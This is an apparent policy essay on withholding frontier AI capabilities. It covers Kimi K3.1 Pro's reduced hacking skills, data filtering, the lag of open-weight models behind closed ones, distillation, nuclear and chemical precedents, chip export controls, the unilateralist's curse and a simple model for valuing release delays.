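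Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to build an attack that can run any code the attacker chooses. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

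| Model | Tasks solved | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | The skill the model would have had if Moonshot had removed nothing |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | The skill that remained after the cuts |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | The skill of the previous model, released in July |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who can exploit four flaws out of five is not much worse off than one who can exploit nine out of ten. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm, Artificial Analysis, also found a large improvement, with an overall cybersecurity score of 64 per cent for K3.1 Pro, up from 41 per cent for K3.

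Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models. In the Reuters story *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of cyber capability. According to Maier, Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

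That comparison makes the release look safer than it was. Filters and access limits prevented criminals from freely using the full abilities of Fable 5 or Astra. Other open models are a better comparison, and here the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test, more than K3.1 Pro did, but scored only 57 per cent on Artificial Analysis's measure. K3.1 Pro may well have increased what people could do without being monitored.

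Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing both scores, since developers rarely reveal how little a safeguard achieved. It may also have been thinking of the Chinese government, which a week earlier had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Moonshot made its cuts late, in a model that already had all of K3's training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a more thorough method, removing documents related to biological threats from the data before training began. The filtered models learned much less about biological threats than models trained on all the data, but were about as good at other things. They also resisted later attempts to train the missing knowledge into them far better than models that had merely learned to refuse, which makes filtering unusually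 well suited to open weights. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or let them search for it.

Halving the training data on a subject seems to reduce a model's knowledge of it much less than removing the data entirely. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out the most hazardous biological material and also cut several ordinary biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the second cut, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. This is probably because texts on the same subject repeat one another, so half of them still contain most of the facts.

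A model can usually learn a specific fact only from a text that states it. A German scientist in 1941 could not have worked out from general physics how much boron was in Siemens graphite, and would have had to measure it or read about it. If a filter removes every training document that states such a fact, a model has no easy way to work it out.

Models learn programming from far more material. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code closely, predict what the program will do with unexpected input, try something, interpret the error and try again. Fixing ordinary bugs takes the same skills, so a model learns them from millions of harmless programs and exercises. Filtering out all of that material would also remove the programming ability that most customers pay for.

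The two companies' results fit this explanation. In 2025 gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks of any kind, and extra hacking practice did not help. K3.1 Pro had much more training in long tasks of many kinds, and its hacking score more than doubled even though Moonshot had removed the security exercises. Some of that skill may have come from security material in K3's original training, so a company that filtered out such material from the beginning might limit hacking skill more than Moonshot did. Nobody has shown that a company could do this and still produce a first-rate programming model.

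Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, but it has limits there too. Much laboratory work also depends on skill, and a model that reasons well may be able to reconstruct some of what the filter removed.

### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lead of closed models by taking each open model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis and finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat it. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

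Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks models can complete.

These figures may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on material that resembles a public test. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The same may be true of hacking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity in July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026),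 by the security company Irregular, found that K3 had caught up with closed models on one long task, but that closed models kept a clear lead on the hardest tasks, which require a model to recover from setbacks.

A developer's real lead is longer than its public one because its staff can use a model before its release. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public got the slightly stronger Fable 5 on 9 June. K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on the index Raschka used, became downloadable on 4 November. By this measure, Anthropic was up to eight months ahead of open models, though anyone could use Fable 5 for the last five months.

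Defenders can do a lot in that time, but their work also becomes more urgent when a capable open model arrives. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report that GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu AI, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Attackers have always been able to learn from a published fix where the flaw was. With an open model like this, they need less skill to exploit it, and no company can monitor them or close their accounts.

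### Distillation and theft

Closed models may be helping open ones catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The answers serve as good worked examples, and a developer can collect them with an ordinary customer account, without access to the weights. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Anthropic had earlier complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

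Fable 5 itself cannot have contributed much to Kimi K3. When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total because of the government's order. Anthropic's older models had been available for much longer and could have contributed more.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at building attacks than at other tasks. This is plausible, since closed models refuse or block many requests for help with attacks and so give an imitator few good answers to copy. If so, filters slow down imitators as well as criminals. But K3.1 Pro made up much of the difference within about three months. In Moonshot's own comparison, it also beat OpenAI's Astra by 65.7 per cent to 58.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, so Moonshot's engineers were evidently doing more than copying.

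Distillation gives developers a reason to restrict access to a model as well as to its weights. A few dozen vetted partners are easy to monitor, but an imitator can hide among millions of customers, who also generate far more answers for it to collect. Trusted access therefore protects a developer's lead better than a hosted release does, even though neither reveals the weights.

Theft of a model's weights would end its developer's lead at once. The thief gets the whole model, including abilities that filters had blocked, and does not need to know how to train one. If stolen weights were circulating openly, some open model would match a closed one exactly, so the measured lag of several months between open and closed models suggests that they are not. But a government that stole a model would probably keep it for its own use, and comparing public models would not reveal the theft.

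### The case for openness

The strongest evidence for publishing weights comes from defenders who cannot send their data to outside AI companies. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) surveyed security practitioners, and 13 of 18 named data privacy as an obstacle to using AI, while 6 named cost. A company that has been attacked may want a model to remove confidential details from its report before sharing it, but sending the report to an outside AI company would disclose those details. With an open model, the company can remove them on its own machines. In the paper's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 removed confidential details as well as the closed models did. Running all the experiments cost about $75 with GLM-5.2, $84 with GPT-5.5 and $207 with Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was less reliable at identifying the technical traces of an attack, where about half of its answers were wrong.

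Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that nobody else examines. Downloaded models also keep working when hosted ones are withdrawn. When the US government's order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in June, people who had GLM-5.2 on their own machines could carry on working. However, attackers who have downloaded a model can't be cut off either, and they need to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

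Open models also give businesses a cheaper alternative. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Cursor used Kimi to help build its programming agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to Kimi K2.6. Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Franzen. Even customers who stay with closed models probably benefit, because their suppliers have to compete.

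Outside researchers can study published weights in ways that a hosted model does not allow, and OpenAI needed other companies' open models to judge the risk of gpt-oss. But most open releases leave out part of what a scientist would want. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its data. Outsiders can test K3.1 Pro, for example, but cannot repeat Moonshot's comparison of it with the unfiltered model.

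Mozilla cares most about who controls the technology. It describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who use their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves, even without a signal. The broadcaster and the farmers own their tools, so no company can raise the price or withdraw them.

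These examples show what openness can do, but they do not show that anyone needs to publish frontier weights. A model small enough to run on a farmer's phone is no help in attacking an operating system. At the frontier, the argument about power applies mainly to companies, universities and governments that can afford the hardware to run a model of K3's size but cannot afford to train one. An open model may be their only way to avoid depending on a few firms in the United States or China.

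*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that anyone claiming a restriction gains time should name the people it affects and what they could use instead. Governments and companies that can train their own frontier models lose little when another developer withholds its weights. Criminals without a laboratory lose more, but so do hospitals and small security teams that cannot use a hosted model. A developer could reduce the loss to these legitimate users by publishing the weights some months after the hosted release (Moonshot waited 12 days), once defenders have had time to use the model and similar open models are about to appear anyway.

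## How well the precedents fit AI

A government that learned how to make ammonia in 1913 still had to build high-pressure plants, and one that understood fission in 1940 still needed uranium and years of engineering. Training a frontier model likewise requires a data centre full of advanced chips, but anyone who gets the finished weights can skip the training. How far the older cases apply therefore depends a good deal on whether the weights have left the developer's control.

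In the table, lead time means how long the first holder had before someone else reached an equivalent. In the last row, it means how far open models trail closed ones.

| Case | Physical bottleneck | Cost of copying | Tacit knowledge | Lead time | Can uses be separated? | Can release be reversed? | Defence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia synthesis | High-pressure plants | Years of engineering | A great deal | About 7 years | Only after the ammonia leaves the plant | No | Ordinary military defences | BASF, then the German government |
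| War gases and nerve agents | Chemical factories | Months to years | Some | 5 months (chlorine), about 8 years (tabun) | Hardly for chlorine, largely for nerve agents | No | Masks for chlorine, nothing ready for tabun | The German army and government |
| Fission research | Uranium and a moderator | Low for a paper, high for a reactor | Some | Weeks to months | No | No | None | Physicists, then Breit's committee |
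| Bomb design | Fissile material | Low for a design, high for a bomb | A great deal in manufacture | At most about 3 years of design work | Largely | No | None adequate | US Congress and officials |
| Civil nuclear technology | Enrichment or reprocessing plants | About 2 years for a basic centrifuge design | Some | Under 10 years for centrifuges | Partly, with inspectors | Suppliers can stop fuel but not recall reactors | Inspections and alliances | Supplier governments |
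| GPT-2 | Rented computing power | About $50,000 | Little | 6 months | No | Not once the weights were public | Imperfect detection | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Chips for training | High to retrain, very low if the weights leaked | Little for users | Under 5 months | Partly, with filters | Yes, while hosted | Software repairs, but slow | Anthropic |
| Cryptographic findings | Unknown | Very low once the method is known | Unknown | Perhaps a few months | The warning, but not the method | No | New standards, slow to install | Two companies and the US government |
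| Open-weight releases | Hardware that users can rent | Hours of downloading | Little | 2 to 6 months | Hardly for hacking, better for biology | No | Software repairs, less for biology | Each developer |

In 1939 the Columbia and Paris laboratories detected the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, because both had read about the discovery of fission and had the equipment to follow it up. The leading AI companies are in much the same position today, and their lead times are also short. BASF and the German nerve-agent programme kept their leads for years, but BASF's rivals had little reason to hurry, and the Allies didn't know that the nerve agent tabun existed.

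The AI cases differ most from the nuclear ones in what defenders can do with the time gained by withholding. Programmers can patch a browser so that an attack no longer works on it, but there is no comparable way to protect a city from a nuclear bomb.

These nine cases probably make secrecy look weaker than it is, however, because they are not a random sample. A secret that nobody ever discovers leaves no case to study, and we would know less about tabun if Germany had won the war.

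### Arguments over the nuclear comparison

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear weapons and AI are more different than alike. They accept that both depend on a scarce physical input, and note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But private firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two, models are easy to copy, and no clear line separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. They would rather governments restrain behaviour than technology, and one precedent they cite is the 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property by hacking.

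Reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade both have peaceful uses, though the paper describes them as having none. Power companies can use reprocessed plutonium as fuel, and the United States exported tons of highly enriched uranium under Atoms for Peace. Governments created much of the division between civil and military nuclear work through treaties and inspections.

Alexander Glaser, of Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, contrasted twentieth-century dual-use technologies with today's in two 2025 lectures, *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* and *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone*. In his account, governments paid for and controlled the earlier technologies. The equipment was often bulky, and inspectors had some chance of telling military from civilian versions. He described today's technologies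 as privately funded, spread throughout society and often impossible to separate into military and civilian uses.

Glaser takes the last two points from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They argue that governments can most easily agree to control a technology when its military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian uses and it is not deeply integrated into civilian life. They call the case where neither condition holds a "dead zone" for agreement, and AI seems to belong there.

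The contrast with AI holds for nuclear reactors but not for chemistry. In 1915, private companies made chlorine and ammonia, much of the economy used them, and a tank of either looked the same whether it was meant for civilian or military use. Governments still banned chemical weapons by defining them according to purpose, although the ban is hardest to enforce for chlorine. A treaty can therefore cover a technology that is widely used and whose civilian and military forms look alike, but inspectors will struggle to verify compliance.

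Glaser also wants engineers to make new technologies "dual-use resistant". His example is nuclear fusion. He and a colleague calculated that the operators of a modified fusion power plant could produce roughly enough plutonium for a bomb every month, so he recommends designing such plants for inspection from the start. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably removing dangerous material from the data before training.

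Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are much keener on the comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They want to apply to AI the methods that have helped keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. This would mean controlling chips, guarding weights and research ideas, and putting safeguards on the models the public uses. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

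Their aim is more modest than the nuclear language suggests. They think protecting weights from the most capable states is implausible, and concentrate on keeping them from terrorists and small hostile governments. They say such controls give governments time to prepare, for example by strengthening infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment, but are not a permanent solution.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and reports several objections that apply to withholding frontier AI capabilities. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 because it would have preserved the American lead. Countries with few chips may likewise see a chip-control club as a way to preserve its members' lead. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can damage both an organisation's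 deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, arguing that nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits don't depend on AI being much like a bomb, so this is a fair reply to critics who only list differences. But the review excluded works that did not engage with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI, so it under-represents people who think the comparison is pointless. Past failures are also useful warnings only if the same policies would fail for the same reasons with AI.

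### When publication helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to compare fields without first deciding which one AI resembles. They ask how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain most when a remedy exists and can reach everyone cheaply.

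By this test, publishing a software flaw usually favours defence, at least once the maker has had time to write a repair. This often takes weeks, and the repair then reaches users automatically. Publication is riskier when the remedy is hard to adopt. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing a centrifuge design is riskier still, because it helps a country make bombs but does not help its neighbour protect itself against them.

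In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks than the software. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, but they don't consider economic growth or the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

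Several researchers who were then publishing language models disagreed. Rowan Zellers, whose team built a fake news generator called Grover, argued that attackers would easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher of Salesforce at first said such models weren't dangerous, and later said their dangers were a reason for openness. Defenders can use a text generator to build a detector. But Zellers's team found that after discarding the fakes its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, so an attacker who has the detector can use it to pick the best fakes.

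Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to choose a norm, but a developer that can't make its rivals follow the norm also needs to know what effect its own decision will have.

The events of 2026 complicate the view that disclosure is safest in software. Mythos Preview was dangerous because it could exploit code, and maintainers could not keep up with Anthropic's reports. Being able to repair a flaw helps little when there are too many to repair. The cryptographic findings are closer to the master keys, since the remedy is replacement rather than repair.

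AI models also bring less skilled people into the Goldilocks zone. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) discusses what Bruce Schneier calls "technique propagation". A few specialists who can cheat a payphone do little harm, but they do much more if one of them writes a program that lets any phone owner make free calls. A capable model can write such a program for people who could not write it themselves.

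### Whether AI is too easy to copy

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, because models spread cheaply once their weights or the know-how are public. An opinion article in Geopolitical Monitor similarly contrasts nuclear supply chains, which governments can track, with AI models, which are code and hard to contain after deployment. Concluding from this that developers cannot withhold AI at all would conflate published weights, published methods and hosted models.

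Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can control them. Unpublished weights are just as easy to copy, but only for someone who can get into the developer's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that public release could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons. A developer that cannot keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service may still be able to keep them from nearly everyone else.

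Methods are harder to keep secret, because employees remember them when they change jobs and people who have never met the researchers can work from a published paper. The two graduates who copied GPT-2 used OpenAI's paper. According to Hatz, Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if security were as strict as it was at Los Alamos.

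As with ammonia, an AI method is useful only to people with the means to apply it, in this case engineers and computing power. But the remaining work takes less time in AI. BASF's competitors needed years, while Raschka finds that several leading open models, from Meta's Llama 3.1 to Amazon's Ergo, were about two to six months behind closed models when their weights came out.

Hosted models are the easiest to withhold. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer after the government's order in June 2026, whereas Canada could do nothing about the reactor it had given India. Distillation can produce only an imitation of a hosted model.

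Frontier AI development is also more concentrated than a count of 51 models suggests. Very few companies could have built Mythos Preview in April 2026. Developers can therefore withhold a new capability from the public, but usually for months rather than years, and only if they keep the weights private.

### Chips as the new uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Unlike algorithms, the chips are physical objects that officials can count, and few companies can make them. They also cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Their strategy would require a licence for each sale of high-end chips, more inspections, and software that checks a chip's location and shuts it down if someone has moved it to the wrong country.

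The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026, the government relaxed the rules and began to consider licences for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case (The Computer & Internet Lawyer, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have obtained even better chips, without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

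Chinese companies could also use chips without importing them. A bomb-maker must physically possess the uranium, but an engineer in Beijing can train a model in a foreign data centre and download the result. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

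Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units on an official measure of the chips' combined processing performance. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing work between buildings. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

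It is too early to measure the effect. The earlier controls did not keep Chinese developers far behind, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. But there were so many ways around those controls that they were a poor test of what strict ones could do.

The same rule abolished an export classification for AI model weights that the government had created in January 2025 and stopped enforcing a few months later. According to Mozilla, Washington also debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. American policy therefore concentrates on the equipment for making models and leaves developers free to publish the weights. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, point out that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

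Better algorithms weaken the comparison further, because they let developers do the same training with fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of a twofold to sixfold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results range from no improvement to 50-fold.

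Suppose a company has a hundredth of the chips that a leading developer used to train today's best model. If training efficiency triples every year, the company can match that model in a little over four years, because 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. The company needs about two and a half years if efficiency increases sixfold every year, and more than six and a half if it doubles.

The leader also advances in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computing power used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Better algorithms help the leader too, so *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) expects the biggest investors to reach each dangerous capability first, with smaller ones following as the cost falls. Chip controls can keep a country behind the frontier for as long as they hold, but they can only delay when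 it reaches any given level of dangerous capability.

Small developers may gain less from better algorithms than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total improvement of about eightfold for very small models, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade. It attributed most of the progress to a few changes whose advantage grows with computing power. If so, a company with few chips would need longer than the simple calculation suggests, and controls would work better.

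But the November threshold is fixed, while algorithms improve. If efficiency triples in a year, a data centre just below the threshold will be able to train a model that would have needed three times the threshold a year earlier. To stop the same models, the government would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would mean monitoring many more data centres.

Chips are more like enrichment plants than like uranium. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but the plants that produce it became far smaller within decades. Controls on enrichment equipment still delayed some countries' weapons programs and exposed others, and chip controls could do the same for AI. Chip controls are least useful against someone who only wants to run a published model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

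### Whether a model has a separable dangerous part

Klyman and Piliero say that no "mode" separates a harmful AI system from a peaceful one, since the system that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Moonshot had limited success in removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which supports their claim in the case of hacking and models with published weights.

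The precedents fit biology less well, where some of the danger lies in particular facts that a developer can filter out of the training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. Filtering separates dangerous capabilities from useful ones only imperfectly, because a user can supply the missing facts.

A hosted model can have something very like a mode, as with the filters that distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5. But a filter sorts requests, and a defender and a criminal may both ask where the flaw in a program is. To tell them apart, the developer has to know something about the user. Trusted access, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, permits or forbids the same thing depending on its purpose. Filters also get in the way of legitimate users, as biologists found with Fable 5, and they offer no protection if someone steals the weights.

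### When one release is enough

If several developers can each publish a dangerous model, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if all of them want only the common good. Each honestly estimates how beneficial release would be, but the estimates vary, and a single one that is too high can lead to release.

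Suppose each of N developers releases a model with probability p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one releases it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five developers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a capability, an invented figure. The chance that at least one releases it is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If they face the same choice once a year, the chance of a release within three years is 79 per cent. If one developer resolves never to release, the chance in a single round falls only to 34 per cent.

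This calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of release. In practice, they read the same research, run similar tests and watch one another. If they all relied on the same evidence and always reached the same decision, the chance of any release would be 10 per cent. Competition could raise the chance. If each developer expected a rival to go first and its own probability rose to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one release would rise to 67 per cent. A rule that bound all five and reduced each probability to 2 per cent would lower that chance to about 10 per cent, a much larger change than any one developer could make alone.

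Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position could share their evidence, take a vote, defer to an institution, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. Breit's committee was such an institution for American fission research. The paper also describes the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can spoil a joint effort. Szilard's earlier plan suffered from this problem.

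Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own advice. Much progress has come from people who ignored the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, treats the objection as a serious weakness in the advice.

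The formula does not determine whether a release is good. If a model is beneficial, having five independent developers protects the public against one developer's excessive caution. The argument for restraint is strongest when a mistake would be both very harmful and irreversible. Such a mistake is possible with open weights but much less likely with a hosted model.

### Weighing a delay

A delay averts harm while it lasts and gives defenders time to make repairs, but the public waits longer for the benefits. In a simple model, the net value of a delay is

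Th + rhD − Tb

T is the length of the delay in months, h is the average monthly harm that attackers would do with the model, and b is the monthly benefit that the public misses. D is the number of months that attacks continue after release, and r is the share of the harm after release that is prevented by repairs made during the delay.

Suppose T is 4, h and b are both 5, D is 12 and r is 20 per cent. The units and numbers are invented.

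| Situation | Harm averted during the delay | Later harm prevented | Benefits delayed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 20 | 12 | 20 | +12 |
| Repairs prevent only 5 per cent of later harm | 20 | 3 | 20 | +3 |
| Monthly harm is 2 instead of 5 | 8 | 4.8 | 20 | −7.2 |
| A rival releases the same hacking skill after one month | 5 | 3 | 20 | −12 |

The last row assumes that defenders complete a quarter of the repairs before the rival's release, that the rival's model has few other uses, and that the first developer still waits the full four months. If the first developer instead released its model as soon as the rival did, the public would lose only one month of benefits and the net value would be +3. A delay that was worthwhile at first can therefore become harmful if the developer continues it after losing its lead.

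Repairs can also make the same delay worth more for software than for bombs. There is no adequate defence against a nuclear weapon, so r is close to zero and a delay helps only while it lasts. Trusted access improves the result because defenders can use the model to make repairs and some of the public benefit arrives early.

The monthly harm, h, is the hardest number to estimate, and an average can hide the most important thing about it, which is whether the harm is steady or comes from a rare disaster. An expected harm of 5 a month could mean a steady stream of thefts, or a 1 per cent chance each month of a disaster that does 500 of harm. The formula treats these alike, but people can insure against theft and recover from it, whereas the disaster may be irreversible. A developer that fears the disaster has reason to accept a longer delay than the formula gives, unless its rivals are about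 to release the same capability.
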